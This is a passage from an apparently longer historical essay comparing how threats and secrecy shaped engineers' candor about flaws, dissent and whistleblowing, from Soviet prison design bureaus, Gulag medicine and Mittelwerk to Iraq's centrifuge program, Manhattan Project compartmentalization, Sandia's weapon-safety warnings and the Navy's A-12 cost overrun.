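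Kerber was not at the meeting, so the details are secondhand. If the story is broadly right, Tupolev, a prisoner, told the head of the secret police that his specification was wrong and won the argument. Few other prisoners could have done this, but the state had almost nobody who could replace Tupolev. He was also criticizing someone else's idea before anyone had built anything. A junior engineer who found an error in his own drawings after the factory had cut the metal was in much greater danger.

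Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, a prisoner in a different sharashka, wrote a much darker account in his novel *The First Circle*. Munk School of Global Affairs' *Medical Investigations in Stalin's Gulag* (2011) describes the research culture in the novel as distorted by informants and violence. A novel cannot establish how often colleagues informed on one another, but even a few informants would have made it risky to mention a fault to a coworker.

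### The cost of sabotage charges

The arrests were already doing damage before any sharashka opened. At the Soviet rocket institute in the mid-1930s, engineers disagreed about whether to concentrate on solid or liquid fuel. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, argued with the institute's director, Ivan Kleymenov, who demoted him, a fairly ordinary penalty for dissent. After the purge reached the institute, the police shot Kleymenov and Korolev's replacement, Georgy Langemak, in January 1938, and arrested Korolev a few months later. His demotion had probably saved his life, because it left him in a less prominent job when the arrests began.

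A state that treats honest failure as sabotage also changes the incentives of everyone still at work. In the earlier example, an engineer who had a 1% risk of prison for reporting a fault was better off reporting it if her chance of being caught hiding it was above 0.6%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance the police will call her report a confession of sabotage. Reporting now brings an expected loss of 5,000 points from prison and 10 from blame, against an expected gain of 50, so it leaves her 4,960 points worse off. She is better off hiding the fault unless her chance of being caught is above 49.6%. The penalty for concealment is unchanged, but it now deters her only from hiding faults that are likely to be discovered.

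The charges also wasted skilled labor. About twenty months passed between Kerber's arrest and his arrival at the bureau. He was an aircraft radio specialist, and his skills were of little use to Soviet aviation while he was in a northern labor camp.

### The aircraft

The prisoners did produce good aircraft. The Tu-2 first flew in January 1941, and the first combat unit to receive it reported very favorably on its performance, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*. The designers had to switch to a different type of engine, and production then stopped when Stalin gave priority to fighters and single-engine attack aircraft. As a result, the Tu-2 did not reach the front in large numbers until the summer of 1944, according to VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016). Most of that delay came from decisions made above the bureau,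 so it is poor evidence against the prisoners' work.

Another team in the same prison system, led by Vladimir Petlyakov, designed a high-altitude fighter and then converted it into the Pe-2 dive bomber, reportedly in about six weeks. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s.

It is harder to say whether coercion helped, because nobody can observe what the same engineers would have built if they had been free. Tupolev's bureau had already dominated Soviet aviation before his arrest, and its aircraft had set dozens of world records. Successful prison bureaus are also better known, because their engineers became famous and wrote memoirs.

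The habits of the prison bureaus may have persisted after the bureaus closed. A generation of leading Cold War weapons designers had worked in the sharashkas, and Siddiqi links their experience there to the "extreme secrecy, strict hierarchies, coercive practices, rigid reporting protocols" of later Soviet engineering. The Soviet defense industry would surely have been secretive anyway, so how much the sharashkas contributed is uncertain. Still, the link suggests that scientists do not immediately become candid again once they are released.

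### Medical research in the camps

The Gulag, the Soviet system of labor camps, had its own medical laboratories. In *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag* (2016), the historian Golfo Alexopoulos used newly declassified files to examine research by and on prisoners. She found that the scientists had to produce work acceptable to the camp administrators and stayed silent about the mass starvation and forced labor around them. They often repeated official myths about the nature of the prisoners' diseases and the threat of patients who faked illness. Many observed dying patients closely instead of treating them aggressively.

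A doctor could mislead readers without inventing any data, by accurately recording a patient's weight loss, swelling and failing heart but leaving out that the patient was starving. The doctors almost certainly noticed the hunger, so reporting failed at the second step, telling someone. Alexopoulos also found a few scientists who challenged the camp system in their research, some subtly and some openly.

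Soviet labor camps employed 1,830 qualified doctors in 1938, and perhaps a third of them were prisoners, according to figures from the historian Dan Healey cited in Nakonechnyi and Pallot (2023), *Silences and Omissions in Reporting Epidemics in Russian and Soviet Prisons, 1890-2021*. The authorities judged medical staff by whether they kept the labor force able to meet the camp's production targets. Doctors also had reason not to report why prisoners were dying, because a doctor who wrote that the work and the rations were killing people would have been accusing the officials who controlled her own rations.

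Nakonechnyi and Pallot also provide a rare comparison of typhus in the same country's prisons under tsarist and Soviet rule. In 1909 and 1910 the head of the tsarist prison administration defended his handling of a typhus epidemic before a skeptical parliament. He said the number of patients had fallen from 3,000 to between 300 and 400, and the government published medical data that critics could examine. Within twenty years typhus was spreading through Soviet camps, and the commandant of the Solovetsky camp published no figures and answered to no parliament. Newspapers stopped covering prison epidemics, and even the existence of an outbreak became highly classified.

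The way prisons handled epidemics changed less than the way they reported them, partly because doctors trained before the revolution continued to work there. Camp staff could still quarantine the sick, but the lessons were no longer shared, and the outside pressure that makes officials act was gone. It was also hard for information to get in. Nakonechnyi and Pallot describe a double isolation, in which Soviet medicine was cut off from Western science and prison medicine was cut off from advances in Soviet civilian clinics.

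Prison authorities at various times made inmates sign nondisclosure agreements, but some news still got out because hundreds of thousands of people passed between the camps and the outside world and talked. This was a kind of whistleblowing, though an outsider who heard a rumor of typhus had no official data to confirm it.

Even the death toll is still disputed. The official figure is about 1.7 million, while historians' estimates of excess deaths run from 2.5 million to 6 million. One reason is that camps released many prisoners who were about to die, which Alexopoulos considers a deliberate way to lower the recorded death rate. If 100 prisoners in a camp of 1,000 were dying and the commandant released 40 of them, he could report a death rate of 6% instead of 10% without falsifying any death certificates.

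Alexopoulos's broader conclusions are contested. Jeffrey Hardy, in a review of her later book, *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2018), argues that its main claims rest largely on indirect or misinterpreted evidence. Healey has a more favorable view of Gulag medicine, citing recovery teams for weak prisoners and separate camps for invalids. Their dispute with her is mostly about how many people died and whether Stalin's government intended the deaths. The claim that researchers left starvation out of their papers is easier to check, since other historians can read the same papers. It is less clear whether the researchers left it out because they were afraid or because they were following secrecy rules, and the two motives were hard to separate in a camp.

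### The Soviet bomb project under Beria

In August 1945 Stalin put Beria in charge of building an atomic bomb. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist with an international reputation, sat on the committee that oversaw the work. That autumn he complained to Stalin in two letters. He said that Beria treated scientists as subordinates and did not understand their work, and compared him to a conductor who waves the baton without knowing the score. He also objected to copying the American approach when Soviet scientists might find a cheaper one. He asked to leave the project and suggested that Stalin show Beria the letter.

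Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December 1945. The following August the government dismissed him from the institute he had founded, and he worked in a makeshift laboratory at his country house until after Stalin's death. Beria reportedly wanted to arrest him and Stalin refused. Kapitsa's letters survive, so there is little doubt about what he said, but the story of Stalin's refusal comes from later recollections.

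Kapitsa was objecting to management and strategy, not reporting a hidden technical fault. He may also have been wrong about the technical strategy, given how quickly the copied design worked. His case shows that a famous scientist could criticize Beria and survive, though he lost his institute. Less famous colleagues could reasonably have expected worse.

Most of the leading physicists stayed, and they seem to have kept considerable freedom in their scientific work. The historian David Holloway, quoted in *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), wrote that "the apparatus of the police state fused with the physics community", but he thought the physicists' autonomy survived inside the administrative system that ran the project. *Stalin's scientists* (Siddiqi, 2014), a review of a book of scientists' biographies, agrees that work on the bomb often protected top physicists from persecution, and adds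 that it even allowed them limited democratic activity inside the Academy of Sciences.

Beria had practical reasons to leave them this freedom. He could not judge the physics himself, and a physicist too frightened to point out a mistake could have wasted years of work. He was also unusually well placed to catch concealment. Soviet spies had obtained details of the American plutonium bomb, so he could compare his scientists' answers with those of people who had already built one, and a test would eventually show whether the Soviet bomb worked. A threat against concealment is credible under these conditions because hidden faults are likely to be found. The first Soviet test succeeded in August 1949.

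Holloway's finding warrants caution for two reasons. First, in *Atomized urbanism* (2021), Siddiqi calls Holloway's book excellent but says Holloway wrote it without access to archival documents and missed some important details. Russian scholars published ten volumes of the project's papers between 1998 and 2009. Second, the accounts of autonomy concern a small elite. Siddiqi criticizes the biographies for this, since they cover a few famous men and leave out the many thousands whose experience was surely different.

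Many of those thousands were prisoners. Gulag labor helped build the project's secret sites, and Siddiqi argues that the closed cities, which did not appear on maps, copied the camps' physical isolation and evasive language. From 1946 the project also included Laboratory B, a sharashka (prison laboratory) in the Urals that studied radiation biology and how to measure radiation doses. The state therefore assigned part of the research on the bomb's long-term hazards to a prison, while giving the free physicists who developed the bomb some autonomy. Radiation later injured many workers at the Mayak plutonium plant and people who lived nearby.

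### Forced labor and the V-2

The scientists and engineers who designed the German V-2, the first liquid-fueled ballistic missile, were mostly willing employees, but concentration camp prisoners assembled it. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a dissertation on the rocket program, treats the use of slave labor as a decision in which the specialists took part. On August 28, 1943, the SS trucked the first 107 prisoners from Buchenwald to tunnels near Nordhausen, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*. Thousands more followed, and the underground factory became known as Mittelwerk.

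The prisoners had no reason to want the rockets to work, because a working rocket would help the people who were killing them. Protecting prisoners from retaliation would therefore not have produced honest reports. Even a prisoner who did want to report a bad weld risked being accused of making it. The Gestapo increased its surveillance, and the SS publicly hanged prisoners for "sabotage", a word that the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* puts in quotation marks.

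The hangings are well established. Some sabotage very likely happened too, because survivors described loosening screws, making weak welds and damaging electrical parts. But it is much harder to prove how many rockets failed because of it. A V-2 that exploded in flight destroyed most of the evidence. A weak weld could come from a saboteur, a starving man whose hands shook, or a civilian foreman in a hurry. The design also had serious problems. In 1944 many test rockets broke up as they fell back through the atmosphere, until the engineers strengthened the body. Wartime shortages also lowered the quality of the parts.

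The people who left accounts had reasons to overstate the sabotage. Managers could use it to excuse bad designs, the SS could use it to justify executions, and survivors could take pride in it after the war. The execution records are also inconclusive, since a man hanged for sabotage may only have cut a piece of leather to mend his shoes.

Free workers built no identical rockets in the months when Mittelwerk was producing its own, so historians lack a direct comparison for estimating how forced labor affected failure rates. Free workers had assembled earlier rockets at the Peenemünde research center, but the design was still changing, so a difference in failure rates could reflect the design.

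The factory produced thousands of missiles, a success if judged by output alone. But while production continued, 5,000 people died between late December 1944 and late March 1945 alone, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville. More than 3,000 others died on the marches that followed. By common estimates, more people died in the Mittelbau camps than in V-2 attacks.

### Iraq's centrifuge deadline

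Of these cases, Iraq's nuclear program most resembles a modern research organization, with salaried experts, ample money and imported equipment. Shortly before 1981, Saddam Hussein dismissed or jailed some officials and scientists. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's top nuclear scientist, objected to the jailing of a colleague, and the regime detained him too. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osiraq reactor. According to Hymans, Saddam then released Jafar from house arrest and put him back in charge, now with orders to pursue a weapon.

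The program went well for a while, which Hymans attributes to the scientists' national pride after the attack. People who work under threat may also believe in the work. In the mid-1980s, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control. He set impossible deadlines, made scientists compete by repeating one another's work, and demanded technical changes that made earlier results useless.

In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the team building gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, how long it would take to get the first one running. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid of displeasing Kamel, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor, an expensive part that spins at very high speed, cracked on its first test.

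Obeidi behaved like the yes man in Prendergast's model. He thought the work would take two years but told Kamel it would take one, and Kamel then gave him 45 days, about one-sixteenth of the time Obeidi thought he needed. If Kamel had heard the real estimate, he might still have demanded 45 days, but he would have known how much risk he was taking.

The story has some weaknesses as evidence. It depends heavily on Obeidi, who published a memoir after Saddam's fall, when he had good reason to present himself as a bullied technician. Nobody else could know what number he had in mind. Hymans uses the episode to support a general theory that coercive management slows nuclear programs, so he had a reason to choose a vivid example. Rotors also crack in well-run laboratories. Obeidi's team did get a prototype centrifuge running by 1990, with help from German engineers.

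The program's overall record supports Hymans better than the anecdote does. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent ten years and about $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Export controls and the difficulty of the work explain some of this. But progress slowed after Kamel took over, while the country, the ruler and many of the scientists stayed the same, which suggests that his management may have contributed. The comparison is imperfect because the work also got harder as it moved from planning to building machines.

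The secrecy was much more successful than the engineering. *Spinning in place* (Hymans, 2012) recounts that a senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency praised Iraq's "exemplary" compliance with its treaty obligations not long before inspectors discovered the program. American intelligence had not known about more than half of the major sites. So nobody outside could have told Saddam that his son-in-law was wrecking the project, even if some foreign government had wanted to.

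### Goals that a test will check

The scores below are rough judgments about the people under threat in each program, and the whistleblowing column is the least certain.

| Case | Candor about flaws | Dissent | Whistleblowing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharashkas | Mixed: design problems were open to discussion, but admitting a mistake was risky | Possible for Tupolev, doubtful for others | No safe route | Good aircraft and engines, with years of skilled work lost to arrests |
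| Gulag medicine | Low: silence on starvation and forced labor | A few researchers | Rumors through released prisoners | Distorted research |
| Soviet bomb | Fairly high among leading physicists | Kapitsa lost his posts | No safe route | Working bomb by 1949, serious radiation injuries |
| Mittelwerk | Very low among prisoners | None in the open, some sabotage | No safe route | Thousands of rockets, many defects, mass death |
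| Iraq | Low under Kamel | Jafar detained | Inspectors learned of the program only after the 1991 war | No weapons-grade uranium |

One explanation for this pattern is that coerced teams can meet narrow goals that a test will check, but hide hazards that are slow to appear or unwelcome. A threat to punish concealment only deters an engineer from hiding faults she expects to be discovered. It can lead her to report a weak wing that may break on a test flight next month but stay silent about radiation, because any cancers may take twenty years to appear and the workers' medical files are secret.

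The sharashkas and the Soviet bomb project fit this explanation well, and Gulag medicine fits its second half. No test would expose a medical paper that left out starvation the way a test flight would expose a faulty aircraft design, and the officials who read the paper did not want to know about the starvation.

Iraq's centrifuge program suggests that coerced teams need more than a clear test. A centrifuge rotor is about as testable as a machine can be, yet years of threats did not produce a working enrichment plant. Tupolev could argue about the specification before his team started work, and Soviet physicists could debate the physics, but Obeidi could not even give an honest schedule. The final test revealed that the rotor was faulty, but an open discussion earlier might have prevented the fault. Petlyakov's team met a similarly short deadline, but it was modifying an aircraft that already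 flew, while Obeidi's team was building its first centrifuge.

Mittelwerk is a different kind of exception. Its managers could count rockets as they left the tunnels, and the prisoners met that target reasonably well. But the count did not show whether a rocket would fly, and by the time one failed, nobody could trace the fault to a particular worker. A narrow goal therefore encourages good work only if the test measures what the program needs and can identify the source of a failure.

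The successes also have other explanations. The Soviet bomb project had a stolen design and priority access to the country's resources. Tupolev's engineers were among the best in the world before their arrest, and many of them wanted to defeat Germany. These advantages could have outweighed a large loss from fear. Five cases, chosen partly because they are well documented, cannot show how large that loss was.

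The claim about slow hazards has better support, but coercion may not be the main cause of the silence about them. Officials classified records of prison epidemics and camp deaths, so even a fearless doctor could not have published them. Radiation injuries take years to appear and are easy to deny in any secret program. Finding out how much of the silence came from threats requires a comparison with secret programs whose scientists were free to resign.

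## Histories of free scientists in closed programs

American scientists developed the atomic bomb, maintained the nuclear stockpile and injected patients with plutonium under secrecy rules, but the civilians among them could resign, and nobody sent them to a labor camp for admitting a mistake. Anyone who disclosed classified facts to an outsider did risk prosecution. When a warning raised within the programs had no effect, however, the reason was usually something other than fear of prison. It is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed, because these programs were also rushed, proud and ambitious, and open organizations with the same faults suppress warnings too.

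### What the Army kept from Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was a partial exception, because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly meeting where scientists discussed the whole project. The production plants were much stricter. In an oral history kept by the Nuclear Museum, W.K. MacCready remembers starting up a separations plant whose managers could not tell operators the identity of any chemical they used. An operator who spilled one could not have looked up its hazards.

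In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a more dangerous gap at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated uranium-235, the explosive isotope. Staff there kept measuring it incorrectly, despite instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, wanted to visit, but the Army at first refused because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium solution, and they told him they would handle the purified material the same way.

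Purified uranium-235 can start a chain reaction if too much of it comes together. At Oak Ridge, this would have released a burst of radiation that killed people nearby. Water makes a chain reaction much easier to start, because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. Feynman put the dangerous amount in water at less than a tenth of the amount needed for a bomb, and perhaps a hundredth. The Army officers who decided what Oak Ridge staff needed to know knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know about the effect of water, so they didn't understand the physics well enough to make that decision.

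Scientists at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts and sent Feynman to deliver them. He found that Segrè had noticed a large lot of boxes in one room but missed another lot on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would otherwise take no responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The remedies were as simple as adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and spacing the boxes farther apart. The engineers set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plant.

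Feynman was a practiced storyteller speaking about thirty years later, so the dialogue is probably tidier than what people said. But the hazard was real, and reporting failed at the first step because the Oak Ridge staff had no way of recognizing the danger. Wartime haste does not explain this very well, because Feynman says the physics they lacked was elementary at Los Alamos, and passing it on took one trip.

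Feynman tells a similar story about the computing group at Los Alamos. Its staff were young soldiers, who could not resign, and for nine months they punched numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times the earlier rate. Part of the speedup may have had other causes, because Feynman had also replaced a distracted manager and the group had started running several problems at once. The best evidence that telling them helped is how they came to handle mistakes. They noticed that a wrong number at first affected only the nearby cards, so they recalculated a small batch around the error while the main batch kept moving. They probably could not have invented this method without understanding the calculation.

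Compartmentalization was meant to limit what a spy could steal, and the project did have spies. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the most open site in the project. His case is a fair argument for compartmentalization, but a weaker one for the secrecy at Oak Ridge, where the staff needed a few facts about neutrons and water but didn't need to know the bomb's design.

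### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists who objected to how the government planned to use the bomb had fewer options than those who found a technical fault. James Franck, a Nobel laureate at the project's Chicago laboratory, had taken his post on the condition that he could eventually give senior officials his views on the bomb's use. In June 1945 he and six colleagues signed the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and they proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

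Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, left the report with Stimson's office, along with a note criticizing it for neglecting the lives the bomb might save. Stimson probably never read the report. Days later, a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

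In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender on published terms. Szilard sent it through official channels. Compton passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves, and it reached Stimson's office on August 1, when Truman was still abroad. The first bomb fell on August 6. Truman apparently never saw the petition, and the Army kept it classified for years after the war.

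People who disagreed with the documents delayed both at the third step, passing them up the chain. In an open institution, the signers could have gone around those people to Congress or the newspapers. Feynman recalls that the mail rules at Los Alamos let staff write to a senator to complain about how the Army ran the place, but they couldn't mention the bomb.

Secrecy could hide a scientist's reasons for resigning. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they could not consider his reasons.

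Whether openness would have changed the decision is much less clear. Truman's advisers wanted to end the war quickly, and the scientists were divided. In a July poll of 150 of them in Chicago, 46% favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% favored a demonstration in the United States, and 15% favored whatever use was most effective militarily. Only 13% opposed any military use. Secrecy limited whom dissenters could tell, and it also kept most of the scientists from knowing much about the state of the war in the Pacific.

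The project was not entirely free of coercion either. In 1942 Groves drafted a letter to have the Hungarian-born Szilard interned as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused to sign it.

### Fifteen years between warning and repair

After the war, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico took charge of the electrical and mechanical parts of American nuclear weapons. Around 1970 its engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see what would happen in a plane crash. They found that a charred circuit board can conduct electricity, so a fire might send power where the designers never intended. To prevent this, they combined "strong links", which block power until the weapon receives a unique signal, with "weak links", which fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

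Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the older weapons carried by aircraft urgently needed these features. Vice president Glenn Fowler agreed. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, by the engineer William Stevens (2001), they took the proposal to Sandia's top managers, where two other vice presidents opposed it. Those two argued that proposing a repair would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money should go to research. The managers sided with the two opponents.

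Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed Major General Ernest Graves at the Atomic Energy Commission, who took no action, so they put the warning in writing. The Fowler letter of November 1974 had the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. Fowler asked the government to retire or repair seven types of weapon over ten years and replace four more. In the meantime, he asked it to keep the weapons on alert only for absolutely necessary missions.

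Stevens says the response was mostly delay, presented as detailed safety studies of each weapon. Sandia set up an exhibit of burned hardware, which reportedly angered two senior officials. The engineers kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it. New bombs with the safety features entered the stockpile starting in 1976, but many older weapons stayed in service without them. In 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons.

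The deadlock ended when people outside the weapons bureaucracy got involved. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, heard a half-hour briefing from Peurifoy and took the matter to the secretary of energy. In spring 1990 the Washington Post published articles on the problem. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that especially worried Sandia, removed from bombers on alert. In December the physicists Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) reported to Congress in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* that concerns "raised recently" had led the government to take "immediate steps". More than fifteen years earlier, Fowler had raised much the same concern about weapons carried by aircraft.

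The first three steps of the reporting chain had worked, in that engineers noticed the hazard, told their managers and got the news to a general. The chain failed at the next step, acting on the news. Stevens attributes this to pride, money and a preference for new projects, which are also common in organizations without secrets. Secrecy protected the officials who thought this way, because almost nobody who could embarrass them knew about the problem. Peurifoy later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver.

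The timing makes it hard to measure how much the publicity mattered. The Cold War was ending in 1990, so taking missiles off alert was a much smaller military sacrifice than it would have been in 1975. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* describes the panel's concerns as mostly resolved a few years later, largely because the older weapons had left service.

The same closed system also had a channel for dissent that sometimes worked very well. From 1960, Pentagon rules required the groups that reviewed the safety of nuclear weapon systems to include any minority opinion in their reports. The only civilian with a vote submitted more than 90% of these opinions. In 1970 one of these civilians, Richard Shay, objected that a knowledgeable crewman could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits of Polaris submarine missiles and launch a missile. The Navy offered some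 quick fixes, and Shay's military allies dropped their support. He persisted, and Sandia's metallurgists helped him show how easily someone could get through the shield. The Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars, and in 1974 Shay received a raise for this and other safety work.

Shay and Fowler both had sound evidence and a way to put it on record. Shay asked for changes to one system and could demonstrate the fault in a single briefing. Fowler wanted the government to restrict or replace weapons across the Air Force, which implied that many senior people had been wrong for years. A dissent channel can force officials to look at a problem, but it can't make them welcome an expensive fix.

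Stevens helped lead Sandia's safety work, so he is hardly neutral about the people who resisted it. He also wrote two versions of his history, and the public one leaves out the outcomes of certain contentious events, which remain classified.

### Sagan and the near misses

Warnings about warheads came from people who had studied them in a laboratory. Outsiders knew very little about the problems crews had in the field until the political scientist Scott Sagan published *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which he wrote to test two theories. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and that leave little time to recover. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, had studied organizations, such as air traffic control, that did dangerous work with very few failures. They credited constant training,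 backup systems and leaders who put safety first.

The American nuclear command looked like an excellent case for the Berkeley group because it had gone decades without an accidental detonation or war. Sagan asked for declassified logs and unit histories, interviewed people who had been on duty, and looked for near-accidents.

He found many, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave pilots the signal to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors. The base had no control tower, so an officer stopped the aircraft by driving toward them and flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba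 toward Florida. Someone had been running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

Even a backup could create a new hazard. The Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968 a bomber on this patrol crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with the station and detected an explosion there, the same signs they expected at the start of a Soviet attack.

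Sagan identified four barriers to learning from such events. The causes of an accident are often ambiguous, leaders protect themselves by blaming operators, people in the field leave embarrassing facts out of their reports, and secrecy keeps the lessons from reaching others. Hospitals also have trouble with ambiguity, blame and incomplete reports, as Edmondson's study of nurses showed, so secrecy can't account for those. Secrecy added isolation and delay. No independent investigator examined the Volk Field alarm the way one would examine an airline near miss, and the public learned of many of these events about thirty years late.

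During the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service before all the equipment was ready. Because they improvised, they may have been able to launch the missiles on their own for a time. Haste caused this risk directly. Secrecy had little to do with it, though secrecy probably made the risk easier to leave out of the official account.

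La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed good organization could rule out accidents, and had only described how a few unusual organizations kept failures far below what one would expect. He also objected to treating the two bodies of work as rival predictions. His reply is reasonable, because a list of near misses can't show that a system is badly run without some idea of how many to expect.

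The disagreement is largely about what a near miss shows. A defender of La Porte can point out that none of the false alarms led to an attack. Sagan would answer that an officer chasing jets in a car was not part of any safety design. The New Jersey alarm also supports Sagan, because the overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not operating, and officers dismissed it only when nobody reported an explosion at the predicted time. But La Porte's group studied organizations that let researchers observe them, while Sagan had to reconstruct events from whatever the military had released.

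### Bad news about the Navy's A-12

The A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers that never flew, provides the clearest evidence on how secrecy affects routine reporting. The Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it in January 1988, under a contract that required the companies to pay any costs above $4.777 billion. It was a special access program from the beginning, so extra security controls applied to every document. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in January 1991, when it was at least $1 billion over budget, 8,000 pounds overweight and eighteen months late, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991).

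Chester Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, had spent three months finding out why the Pentagon's leaders learned of this so late. A teaching case from IMA, the management accountants' association, follows his findings closely. Debbie D'Angelo, the Navy's lead cost analyst on the aircraft, received the contractors' monthly figures and regularly briefed the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, who then reported to the Pentagon.

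| 1989 | D'Angelo's estimate of final cost | Elberfeld's report |
|---|---|---|
| February | $4.575 billion, or about $5 billion at worst | $4.12 billion |
| May | About $5 billion | $4.415 billion |
| July and August | Over $5 billion | $4.415 billion |

Elberfeld could have seen at the time that his figures were too low. Analysts use a standard formula to estimate a contract's final cost. Suppose a company has a total budget of $100 million and has spent $25 million on work budgeted at $20 million. It is getting 80 cents' worth of work for each dollar, so the remaining $80 million of work will probably cost $100 million, for a total of $125 million. Christensen, in *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost*, explains that this figure is usually a minimum, because contracts that start badly seldom recover. D'Angelo's office put only this minimum in writing, to give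 Elberfeld "maximum flexibility" in presenting his program. Elberfeld's official estimate was even lower. He told investigators that he expected the contractors' performance to improve.

Secrecy then kept others from checking his numbers. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program office did not send Navy headquarters a performance report it would normally have sent, because the software for preparing it was on a computer without security clearance. In 1989, Tom Hafer, a Pentagon budget analyst, sent the office about six pages of questions. The staff cited special access and refused to send written answers. He had to read the answers in their office and could not take notes. D'Angelo was there, under orders not to discuss the figures, and when he told her his conclusions, she nodded slightly. Hafer estimated that the aircraft was two years late and $500 million over the ceiling. Senior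 officials opposed his draft, and the comptroller withdrew it.

Gary Christle's office at the Pentagon routinely checked large contracts but had no access to the A-12 contract until March 26, 1990. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, recalls that a colleague who got clearance that day reported almost at once that the contract was a disaster. Christle then looked at the data and put the overrun at $1 billion or more. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, so he may flatter the office a little, but the other accounts agree about how quickly it found the problem. D'Angelo had been warning for about a year that costs could pass the ceiling.

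Access to the files did not get Christle's warning accepted. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard the estimate on April 4 and thought it conflicted with everything else he had heard. He considered Christle knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on this aircraft. Christle was new to it only because secrecy rules had kept him out, so the rules both delayed his warning and made it easy to dismiss. It would have helped if Betti had known that the Navy's own analyst, D'Angelo, agreed with Christle. But someone had kept her out of the meeting where Christle presented his figures to the program office, although he had asked for her to be there. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program seemed to be in reasonable shape.

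Classification had very little to do with what happened next. On May 4 the contractors admitted to Elberfeld that they would probably exceed the ceiling, and he wanted to tell Gerald Cann, an assistant secretary of the Navy. His superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, reportedly objected that Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld cut his briefing to two pages and then to one, but Calvert told him not to bring it. Elberfeld kept quiet at the meeting with Cann, which was about buying the first six production aircraft. The Navy ordered them on May 31 for $1.198 billion, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The contractors formally told the Navy about the overrun the next day.

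Ambition and haste caused much of the damage. The contractors had allowed nine months for a stage that normally took fourteen. They had accepted a fixed price for technology they had not mastered, and forecasting an overrun would have reduced their progress payments. Beach blamed an "abiding cultural problem" that he thought other defense programs probably shared. Christensen cites later research showing that program offices across the Defense Department had been underestimating costs, including on contracts without special access. Beach also concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problem if people had used them properly, and the inspector general considered his account accurate.

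So secrecy probably did not cause the over-optimism, but it delayed the discovery of it by perhaps a year and weakened the position of the person who discovered it. Beach's team seems to have thought this worth fixing, since Abba recommends closing the gaps in oversight caused by security requirements.

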